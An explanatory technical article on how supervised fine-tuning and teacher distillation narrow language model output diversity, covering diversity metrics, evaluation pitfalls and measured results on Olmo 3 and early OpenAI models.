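# How supervised fine-tuning and teacher distillation narrow language model outputs

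## Supervised fine-tuning, distillation and what a narrowed output distribution is

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers further train a language model pretrained on general text, using prompts paired with written responses, so that it answers requests instead of just continuing them. After SFT and the training stages that follow it, a model's responses vary less than before. If a user asks such a model ten times for a short story about a lighthouse, the ten stories may well share a plot, a mood and the keeper's name. Researchers call this effect narrowing, diversity collapse or mode collapse.

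Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no reward. But researchers usually attribute the loss of output diversity to the last part of training, which optimizes the model toward responses that people prefer or scoring models rate highly. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, read much of the earlier literature as agreeing that such training harms diversity. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) names post-training as a whole as the cause that researchers have identified most consistently. How much variety has a model already lost by the end of SFT? Why does it lose it, and which of the trainer's choices (the data, the model that wrote the data, the loss function, the length of training, the format of the examples) affect how much it loses?

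### From next-token prediction to a finished assistant

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different responses. The model's output distribution is the probability distribution over these complete responses, and the probability of each response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

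Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token of ordinary documents. A web page that opens with a question may continue with an answer or with five more questions, so a base model's continuations vary a great deal and many of them are useless. SFT normally comes next, followed by preference optimization, which uses either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF trains a reward model on human comparisons, then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

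The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a useful example because the institute released the data and the saved model at every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, then a shorter stretch on long documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning follow in that order. The midtraining mix deliberately includes instruction data and reasoning traces, so even this "base" model has already trained on some text of the kind used in SFT and is not an untouched starting point.

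The model that developers save after SFT, before any preference optimization or reinforcement learning, is the supervised-only checkpoint.

### What the cross-entropy loss rewards

An SFT dataset pairs each prompt $x$ with a reference response $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$, usually just one. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$L(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's next-token distribution and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reference before token $t$. (Implementations often divide by the number of tokens.) If a three-token reference has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the model gives the whole response a probability of 0.1 and the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3. The loss reaches zero only when every reference token has probability 1.

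The loss rewards the model only for making the reference more likely, so it gives no credit for a different response that would have served just as well. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the reference's probability lowers the total probability of all other responses. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, express the same loss as a comparison between the model's next-token distribution and a "one-hot" target, which puts probability 1 on the token in the data and 0 on every other token. They point out that the observed token is rarely the only valid continuation.

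SFT does not necessarily narrow a model's outputs, even when each prompt has only one reference answer. Similar prompts elsewhere in the dataset have different reference answers, and a model that generalizes across them can learn a range of answers.

### Distillation, and who writes the references

People wrote the first reference responses, and for some tasks they still do. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used both human-written and model-written references in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Their summarization models trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human summaries, while the references for their instruction-following models came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

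The second arrangement is now the normal one. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the change to models of the GPT-4 class, which could write better completions than most human writers supply at scale, and far more cheaply. He judges that synthetic text has largely won for instruction data, with exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets have also grown to a size that would probably be impractical to pay people to write. According to *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course, the Stanford Alpaca dataset of 2023 had 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset of 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that synthetic text tends to lack diversity and to inherit errors, even when its makers seed it with human writing.

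In distillation, as practitioners use the term, a student model trains on responses generated by a teacher model. The term originally referred more narrowly to the method Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, in which the student learns to match the teacher's entire probability distribution, including the probabilities of tokens that don't appear in the text. Kim and Rush adapted the idea to generated text in 2016. Matching distributions token by token is computationally feasible, but matching them over complete responses is not, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush therefore approximated the teacher's distribution over responses with a single high-probability response and trained the student on it with ordinary cross-entropy. Lambert observes that this amounts to SFT on text the teacher wrote.

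A distillation dataset can leave out much of what the teacher could generate. For one experiment, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) used Qwen3-4B to generate one response to each of 200,000 mathematics prompts, discarded truncated and repetitive responses, and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the rest. It sampled the responses at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, and with a top-p of 0.95, which cuts off the least likely tokens at each step. The student was thus trained on at most one response per prompt, and the sampling settings had already made the teacher's rarer outputs less likely or excluded them. Teams may also reuse such a dataset. The pipeline in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) generates teacher responses once per dataset and trains students of several sizes on them.

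Distillation can also use only a few teachers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million traces by two teachers.

### Entropy, collisions and the effective number of responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the answers, each weighted by its probability $p$. Here it is 1.28, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if one answer had all the probability, and would reach its maximum of 1.39 (the logarithm of four) if all four were equally likely.

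Collision probability is the chance that two independent draws for the same prompt give the same answer. It equals the sum of the squared answer probabilities. For four answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The effective number of responses is one divided by the collision probability, here about 3.3, which means the model repeats itself as often as one that chooses evenly among 3.3 answers.

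The exponential of entropy is also an effective number, and it equals 3.6 in this example. The two numbers can differ much more. If one answer has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the collision-based number is 3.9 and the entropy-based number is about 14, because squaring the probabilities gives the rare answers very little weight. *LP-SFT* (2026), which proposes a gentler SFT loss, uses both numbers for next-token distributions. A study that reports only the collision-based number can miss changes in the rare answers.

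Two long texts almost never match word for word, so an exact collision count is useless for essays or programs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no match with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and defines collision as the expected similarity of two independent responses to the same prompt. If the score is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, this definition is the same as the original.

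### Narrower than what?

"Narrow" is a comparison, and two different comparisons often go under the one name. One asks whether the model is narrower than the base model it came from. The other asks whether it is narrower than its target distribution, meaning the people or models whose responses it imitates. An invented case shows that the answers can conflict:

| Source of the answers | Probabilities of the four answers | Collision probability | Effective number |
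|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Human writers of the references | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Model after SFT | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 | 2.4 |

SFT made this model's outputs less varied than the base model's, but they are still more varied than those of the people it learned from. A researcher who compared it only with the base model would have reported a collapse. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's, and call a ratio above 1 mode collapse and a ratio below 1 over-dispersion. This model's ratio is 0.81, so it is over-dispersed.

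Karouzos and colleagues measure narrowing against the base model, while Wu and colleagues measure it against human writing such as Goodreads book reviews. Wu and colleagues define "generative monoculture" as less variation than the human source shows in some attribute, such as the sentiment of a review or the algorithm in a program. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive sameness depends on the baseline used.

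Neither baseline is ideal. Some of a base model's spread is unwanted errors and irrelevant text. A target may itself be narrow, and a student that perfectly reproduces its teacher's variety has a ratio of 1 even if the teacher's outputs are far less varied than human writing. Work on RLHF often uses a third comparison, between the finished model and its supervised-only checkpoint. Kirk and colleagues found a substantial drop in variety between the two, but because the comparison starts after SFT, it can't measure any variety that SFT removed.

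Per-prompt diversity is the variation among repeated responses to one prompt, while across-prompt diversity is the variation among responses to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues measured both by drawing 16 responses to each of 500 inputs. They calculated per-prompt diversity by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the scores, and across-prompt diversity by scoring the set formed from the first response to each input. A model that gives every prompt its own fixed, distinctive answer has no per-prompt diversity but high across-prompt diversity. If a model instead picks at random from the same sixteen stock replies for every prompt, its responses to any one prompt vary, but its responses across 500 prompts are repetitive. Unless otherwise qualified, "narrowing" means a fall in per-prompt diversity relative to a stated reference.

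### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between a target distribution $p$ and a model distribution $q$, and its value depends on which one the responses are drawn from. Forward KL averages $\log(p/q)$ over responses drawn from the target. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a response the target can produce, so minimizing it pushes the model to cover all of the target's possible responses. Reverse KL averages $\log(q/p)$ over responses drawn from the model. It penalizes responses that are unlikely under the target but hardly penalizes omissions, so a model can keep it low by concentrating on a few responses that are likely under the target.

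With the same four answers as the target, a model that gives the first two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and never gives the others has a reverse KL of only 0.36, but its forward KL is infinite.

Lambert shows that cross-entropy, averaged over the target's responses, equals the target's entropy plus the forward KL. Training cannot change the target's entropy, so minimizing cross-entropy also minimizes the forward KL. In theory, then, SFT should preserve the variety of whatever it imitates. This is hard to reconcile with the one-hot target above, and much of the disagreement about SFT is over which description fits a real run, with a limited number of prompts and one response to each.

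### When narrowing does harm, and when it is wanted

Users of reasoning and coding models often sample many answers and keep one that passes a test. The relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Two models can each answer 30% of attempts correctly and still differ in pass@10. A model with a 30% chance on every problem reaches 97% with ten samples, while a model that always solves the same 30% of problems and always fails the rest stays at 30%. Later training also depends on varied samples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) stress in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that preference learning and reinforcement learning search for better responses by sampling from the model produced by SFT.

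Variety is much of the point of creative work, and a user who presses the regenerate button wants something different. Wu and colleagues worry about a broader harm on contested questions, where students may form opinions from a model that presents only one side, and the other side may eventually disappear from public discussion.

Narrowing can also be what a developer wants. If only the first of the four answers is correct, a model that learns to give it every time goes from 3.3 effective responses to 1 and loses nothing of value. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute diversity twice, over all responses and over only the correct ones, to distinguish the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* likewise measures diversity only among outputs above a quality threshold. Separating good responses from bad ones is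 easy for arithmetic problems, which come with an answer key, but for a poem or a political opinion someone first has to decide which responses count as good.

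## Measuring how narrow a supervised checkpoint is

To measure narrowing, an evaluator samples several responses to each of many prompts, scores how much the responses to each prompt differ, and compares the average score with a reference. Misleading results mostly come from comparing two models unfairly or using a metric that measures the wrong kind of difference.

### Reference, prompts and samples

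The evaluator has to choose a reference first, because it determines which data are needed. Measuring what SFT changed requires the exact checkpoint SFT started from. To compare a model with its target distribution, the evaluator needs several independent responses from the target to the same prompt, so a dataset with one reference response per prompt is not enough. If the target is a teacher model, the evaluator can sample it again. For human targets, Skobelev and colleagues used opinion surveys, in which many people answer the same question, and kept only combinations of question and demographic group with at least 60 respondents.

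The prompts should allow several good answers. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, chose three tasks that constrain the response to different degrees: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word opening. They left out summarization and translation, where variety is not necessarily desirable. The prompts should also be absent from the fine-tuning data, because repeating a memorized reference answer would look like general narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 post-training data for 13-token sequences from their test sets. They found negligible overlap for nine of their 15 benchmarks and 7–30% for the other six.

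The next choices are the decoding settings and the number of samples per prompt, K. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, using about 500 prompts for most tasks. Sixteen responses give 120 pairs, which is plenty for estimating average similarity over hundreds of prompts but not for finding rare answers. An answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time.

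### Metrics that count words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Self-BLEU takes each response in turn and measures how much its n-grams overlap with those of the other responses, so a high score means little variety. (Some papers report one minus the score.) Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in the whole set by the total number. This penalizes long responses, which inevitably reuse common words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) therefore divides by the number of different n-grams that chance would produce:

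$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ is the total number of n-grams, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The correction can be slight. When $V$ is 100,000 and $T$ is 10,000, the denominator is about 9,500, so EAD is 5% higher than plain distinct-n.

All of these metrics fail when responses repeat the same content in different words. Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to write sets of five responses with either high or low variety of content, and encouraged them to vary the wording in both. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one low-variety set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", while a high-variety set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?". Distinct-n could not separate the two kinds of set. Metrics that used neural similarity models did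 better, and human raters did much better than any automatic metric.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 metrics and found the same weakness. In one example, four sentences describe a couple walking a dog in the park, in slightly different words. A second set covers more situations, including a couple who leave the dog at home. Inverted Self-BLEU, where higher means more varied, was 0.593 for the paraphrases and 0.486 for the second set. N-gram metrics also gave high scores to sentences with randomly shuffled words.

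Lexical variety can therefore rise while semantic variety falls. On a story-writing benchmark, Karouzos and colleagues measured an EAD of 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.73 for the supervised checkpoint of its reasoning version, and the average embedding distance between stories (a measure of difference in meaning) fell from 0.54 to 0.24. They conclude that post-trained models express the same content in more varied words. Repetition within the base model's responses may also contribute to the gap in EAD. EAD pools the n-grams of all the responses, so a base model that repeats one paragraph until it reaches the length limit gets a low score even if its stories have nothing in common.

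### Metrics that compare meaning

A sentence-embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The embedding-based score is close to 0 when the responses mean much the same and near 1 when they are unrelated. Embeddings capture topic better than detail, so two solutions to a mathematics problem can have similar embeddings even if they reach different answers. Embeddings may also miss the end of a long text. The encoder that Karouzos and colleagues used, all-mpnet-base-v2, processes only the first 384 word pieces by default, while the stories they scored averaged about 700 words.

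The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of responses. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the K-by-K similarity matrix divided by K. Five copies each of two unrelated texts have a Vendi score of 2, while nine copies of one and one copy of the other have a score of 1.4. Karouzos and colleagues note that agreement between the Vendi score and the embedding distance is not independent confirmation if both use the same embeddings.

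Diversity metrics based on natural-language inference (NLI) use a classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of responses, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, average over both directions, and subtract the mean from 1. A score near 0 means the responses entail one another, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and anything higher means they contradict one another on balance. The metric can detect opposed opinions in similar wording, but a model that makes inconsistent errors also gets a high score. The method compares the first sentence of one response with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second and so on, so reordering a response can change its score.

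NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts that invite varied answers, uses a trained classifier to judge whether responses differ in substance. Its Distinct score, which is unrelated to distinct-n, counts the different kinds of answer among ten responses. The score doesn't reflect how often each kind occurs, so ten responses split evenly between two kinds score 2, as do nine of one kind and one of another.

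Zhang and colleagues found that embedding-based metrics agreed with their diversity ratings for both good and bad sentences, whereas n-gram metrics were reliable only for good ones. But those ratings came from GPT-4o, which matched human judgments about 81% of the time, so the test partly measures agreement between models. GPT-4o also showed a position bias. When the researchers asked it to choose the more varied of two sets, it chose the second 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. They switched to having it score each set from 1 to 5 and averaged five runs.

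### Syntax trees, token entropy and the collision ratio

For programs, an evaluator can compare syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its comments or formatting. Karouzos and colleagues break each tree into subtrees of up to four levels and calculate the share of subtrees that two programs do not have in common. Skobelev and colleagues count the insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other, after standardizing variable names and constants. Both methods can score two programs as different when they use the same algorithm but write its loop differently, and neither can score a program that does not parse.

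To measure token entropy, the evaluator records the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each position and averages the values, without comparing texts. If the preceding text comes from the model's own samples, the sum over positions is an estimate of the entropy of the complete response distribution. If it comes from reference responses, the result instead measures the model's uncertainty while it follows someone else's text. Both versions count a choice between "big" and "large" as variety. A story's whole plot may also depend on one uncertain token near the start, which barely affects an average over 700 words.

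Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy on held-out text, is a poor substitute for a diversity metric. Tevet and Berant point out that a chatbot that always answers "I don't know" has infinite perplexity if the test data contain any other reply. A model that picks every token uniformly at random also has very high perplexity, even though its outputs are extremely varied.

Of these metrics, only the collision ratio (the model's collision probability divided by the target's) has a target distribution built in. Estimating it from a small sample requires some care. Suppose ten people give three different answers, with counts of 5, 3 and 2. Squaring the shares gives a collision probability of 0.38, which is too high because it counts each person as agreeing with themselves. Skobelev and colleagues count only pairs of different people:

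$$\hat{C} = \frac{\sum_a m_a(m_a-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

where $m_a$ of the $m$ people give answer $a$. Here the result is 28/90, or 0.31. For multiple-choice surveys they calculate the model's side directly from the probabilities it gives the listed options, with no sampling. For programs, they average a tree similarity over pairs.

The ratio can be 1 even when the model and the target give different answers. For example, a model could put 70% of its probability on an opinion that hardly anyone holds, while 70% of the target population holds the opposite opinion. With a graded similarity score, the ratio also depends on how similar unrelated texts are. If two unrelated programs score 0.5, a large loss of variety may raise the ratio only slightly above 1, so ratios from different similarity measures are not comparable.

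### Counting only the good responses

Every diversity metric can reward bad output. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model with several loss functions. By Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied text, short stories from a loss called λ-PR were by far the most varied, scoring 3.7 against the base model's 11.4. But they scored only 2.5 out of 5 for quality, against 3.9 for the base model, and the researchers judged them unusable.

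To correct for this, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the embedding distance among correct responses from the distance among all responses. The difference is the variety that comes from errors. The invented example below uses a simpler score, the share of pairs of answers that differ. Two checkpoints each answer "Name a bird that cannot fly" ten times.

| Invented data | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
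| Penguin | 3 | 6 |
| Ostrich | 2 | 3 |
| Kiwi | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or irrelevant, all different | 4 | 0 |
| Pairs that differ, all responses | 41 of 45 (0.91) | 27 of 45 (0.60) |
| Pairs that differ, correct responses only | 11 of 15 (0.73) | 27 of 45 (0.60) |

The score fell by 0.31 over all responses but by only 0.13 among correct ones, so a little over half of the apparent narrowing came from removing errors. Both checkpoints named three different birds in ten attempts, so a user collecting different correct answers has lost nothing. A fall of 0.13 on one prompt could easily be chance, so an evaluator would average over several hundred prompts and resample them to get a margin of error.

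The size of the correction varies a lot between tasks. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Karouzos and colleagues found that embedding distance fell from 0.41 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.11 for one supervised checkpoint. Among correct programs, it fell only from 0.12 to 0.11. The figure for the base model needs caution, since they report that 1.6% of its HumanEval programs were correct in one set of results and 18% in another, perhaps because they extracted or tested the code differently.

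Filtering also changes which prompts the measurement includes. A distance between correct responses requires at least two of them, so a weak base model can be measured only on the easier prompts, while the fine-tuned model can be measured on nearly all. Skobelev and colleagues faced a similar problem with programs that did not parse, which left one of their starting models with a usable score on only 986 of 2,647 problems. They repeated the comparison on the problems that had scores both before and after fine-tuning, and their conclusion held. An average over pairs does not systematically depend on the number of correct responses per prompt, but the Vendi score and any count of different answers tend to rise with it, so the evaluator should draw equal-sized subsets.

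If a task has no answer key, people or a judge model must score quality. Tevet and Berant found in pilot experiments that people rate a varied set as less varied if its responses are poor, so they had raters score the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten responses. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) note in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that human evaluation alone does not catch a model that copies sentences from its training data. Their measure combines human ratings with model probabilities to estimate how often the best possible classifier would fail to tell human text from machine text.

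### Comparisons that mislead

A base model often ignores the request, or answers it and then starts an unrelated document. Both failures inflate diversity measured by embedding distance. Including a few worked examples in the prompt and setting a rule for where to cut the output remove much of the problem, and quality filtering should remove the rest.

SFT usually changes how long responses are, which can also make diversity scores misleading. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not explain their results, because diversity was 0.13 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.26 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, although responses to both were about 140 words long. But those figures are averages over 13 models, so they are weak evidence of whether a change in length between the base model and the supervised checkpoint affects the score on a single task. Cutting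 both models' responses to the same length is a more direct check.

Comparing models at identical sampling settings tests what training did to the model, while using each model's recommended settings shows what users will get. Karouzos and colleagues used identical settings, then ran the base model again at its recommended temperature of 1.0. Compared with that run, the matched settings lowered its embedding distance by 11% on average, its EAD by 18% and its NLI score by 3%. But the recommended settings also lower top-p from 0.95 to 0.7, which works against the higher temperature, so the test does not isolate the effect of temperature. A fuller comparison runs each model at several temperatures and plots diversity against quality. Tevet and Berant concluded that settings like temperature mostly affect wording, so raising the temperature may not restore much variety of content.

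Chat templates, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, can reduce diversity by themselves. If only the supervised checkpoint uses one, comparing it with the base model mixes the effect of the template with the effect of training. Running the supervised checkpoint both with and without the template separates the two effects.

Finally, a model described as "base" may already have been post-trained. Skobelev and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so their results do not show how SFT changes a model fresh from pretraining. Klypa and Cherednichenko included Qwen-3-8B, which was already post-trained. On short stories, its Self-BLEU fell from 24.9 to 22.3 after ordinary SFT, which looks like a slight gain in variety, whereas Self-BLEU roughly doubled for the other five models. Even without a template, Qwen-3-8B kept starting with step-by-step reasoning. Olmo 3, whose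 midtraining data include instructions, is a milder case.

### A short checklist

- Name the reference, and check what post-training or instruction data it has already seen.
- Use several hundred prompts that allow more than one good answer and do not appear in the fine-tuning data.
- Report K, temperature, top-p, the length limit and the template for every model.
- Score each prompt separately, with one metric for wording and at least one for meaning.
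- Report diversity for all responses and for good responses only, on prompts that both models can answer.
- Repeat the comparison with responses of equal length and at more than one temperature.
- Give a margin of error, and read some of the samples.

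## What measurements show for base, supervised-only and preference-trained models

### The text-davinci-002 episode

Mode collapse became a common topic in 2022 because of an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer janus, described how the model put most of its probability on very few outputs, while the older davinci model spread it widely. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. janus speculated that RLHF was responsible. OpenAI had published little about the model's training, and it emerged only later that the company had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, without RLHF. By then many readers associated mode collapse with RLHF, and the assumption persisted in later posts.

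*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, another LessWrong post, by the AI safety company Conjecture, then checked the connection by comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The first version used davinci as the base model, but the researchers added code-davinci-002 after commenters pointed out that both newer models descended from it. They measured the entropy of the probabilities each model gave to the numbers from 0 to 100. text-davinci-002 collapsed on both of the earlier post's random-number prompts, but text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97. Across these and two further prompts, which imitated a Python session and a Unix command line, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

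Conjecture suggested that this is because RLHF usually penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, which limits how far entropy can fall, while ordinary SFT does not.

One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002 when he used them to write poetry. He also doubted that next-token entropy was the right measure, because a model can have many options at every word and still end every story with a wedding party. The researchers called their conclusions uncertain and later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report contained an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

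A few random-number prompts are not enough to establish whether SFT or RLHF narrows outputs more, but the episode shows that a model's outputs can collapse without reinforcement learning. Human preferences still influenced text-davinci-002, because people's ratings determined which samples OpenAI trained it on.

### Earlier studies and their baselines

Kirk and colleagues' comparison started after SFT and left out the base model, so it cannot show how much variety SFT removes.

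O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia family of open models in *Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models*. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study for locating the collapse at the reward step in creative tasks, while Klypa and Cherednichenko cite it as earlier evidence that fine-tuning reduces the variety of a pretrained model's outputs. Both can be correct if each stage narrowed the outputs and the reward step narrowed them most. The conclusion that fine-tuning reduces variety also requires a comparison with the base model.

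Karouzos and colleagues list further disagreements. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that variety in story writing fell most at DPO, whereas Dang and colleagues (2025) blamed SFT for a loss of variety in reasoning, where pass@k declined. These studies used different models, data and tasks, so their findings could all be correct for the cases they tested.

### Three lineages from one base model

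Karouzos and colleagues used the public Olmo 3 checkpoints to follow a single base model through several post-training recipes. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three Think models, three Instruct models and six RL-Zero models.

The Think and Instruct lineages both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their SFT data are 2.3 million traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

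The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and deleted the reasoning before scoring, so their results describe the variety of final answers. Averaged over the tasks, the Think lineage lost 62% of the base model's embedding distance at SFT and another 4 percentage points at DPO, then regained 4 points in reinforcement learning. The Instruct lineage lost 38% at SFT, 23 points at DPO and 5 points in reinforcement learning. The finished models therefore had similar variety, with 38% of the base model's distance left in Think and 34% in Instruct. The RL-Zero models kept 93%.

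DPO removed about a tenth of the variety left in the supervised Think checkpoint and more than a third of that left in the supervised Instruct checkpoint. The small loss of variety in Think does not show that DPO is harmless, because the supervised checkpoint had little left to lose.

The averages also combine tasks with very different losses. In Think, SFT removed 80% of the base model's distance on XSum, a news summarization set, and 45% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. In Instruct, the loss ranged from 8% on TruthfulQA to 73% on HumanEval. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, SFT removed 75% in Think and 65% in Instruct. On story writing, it removed 56% in Think and 49% in Instruct.

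In Karouzos and colleagues' per-task results, Instruct lost more than Think at SFT on IFEval (51% against 45%) and on WildBench, a collection of real user requests (61% against 52%), and the two tied on HumanEval. Yet Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more on all 15 tasks.

The gap between the lineages also depends on the metric. The average Vendi score, an effective number of responses, was 3.4 for the base model, 1.8 for the supervised Think checkpoint and 2.3 for the supervised Instruct checkpoint. This matches the embedding distances, which are computed from the same embeddings. SFT had a much smaller effect on the NLI score, which reflects whether responses entail or contradict one another. That score fell from 1.03 to 0.95 for Think and 0.93 for Instruct, making Instruct slightly narrower than Think by this metric.

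The 93% for RL-Zero also needs qualifying. Much of the RL-Zero models' variety may have survived simply because this training changed the base model so little. On GSM8K, the base model's first answer was correct 56% of the time, the RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, and the finished Think model scored 93%. A judge model preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's about half the time.

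### How much of the loss was errors

The table gives the embedding distances Karouzos and colleagues measured for the base model and the two supervised checkpoints, over all responses and over correct ones only. MBPP contains short programming problems, and the two MATH sets contain competition problems.

| Task | Base, all | Think-SFT, all | Instruct-SFT, all | Base, correct | Think-SFT, correct | Instruct-SFT, correct |
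|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.110 |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.107 | 0.179 | 0.145 | 0.080 | 0.140 |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.098 |
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.191 | 0.172 | 0.333 | 0.180 | 0.171 |

In Think-SFT, the distance among correct responses fell 66% to 97% as much as the distance among all responses, so SFT did more than remove errors. The percentage was highest on IFEval, probably because a response can follow a format instruction in many ways. HumanEval was the exception, with errors accounting for nearly all of the apparent narrowing.

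On MBPP, Karouzos and colleagues describe 38% of the narrowing as genuine. However, the distances they report imply that about 65% is genuine for the finished Think model and 62% for the finished Instruct model, so 38% may be the share due to removing errors. The average syntax-tree difference between two correct MBPP programs also suggests substantial narrowing. It was 0.93 for the base model, 0.68 for Instruct-SFT and 0.53 for Think-SFT. On HumanEval the three figures were much closer, at 0.59, 0.59 and 0.53.

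The researchers also conclude that Think models keep more variety among correct answers than Instruct models. The finished Think models do so on four of the table's five tasks, mostly by small margins. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, however, the Instruct models have more variety on four of the five. DPO and reinforcement learning then removed variety that SFT had left in Instruct.

Some of the variety that DPO removed was not worth keeping. On CNN/DailyMail, another news summarization set, the supervised Instruct checkpoint had an embedding distance of 0.223, but a judge model preferred its summaries to the references only 20% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model. After DPO, the distance was 0.075 and the win rate was 95%. On the two MATH sets, however, DPO cut the distance among correct answers by about 40%, and accuracy fell slightly.

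Low variety among correct answers makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, this majority vote over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the finished Think model's by only 0.4. But Think was already correct 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve.

### Switching the reasoning off

The Think models might give similar answers because they reason before answering. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning block, which made the models answer directly. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the models' weights rather than caused by the response format.

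Their per-task results support this for most tasks but not for summarization. On the three summarization sets, the supervised Think checkpoint kept an average of 32% of the base model's embedding distance with reasoning and 72% without it. On the other 12 tasks, it kept an average of 39% both with and without reasoning.

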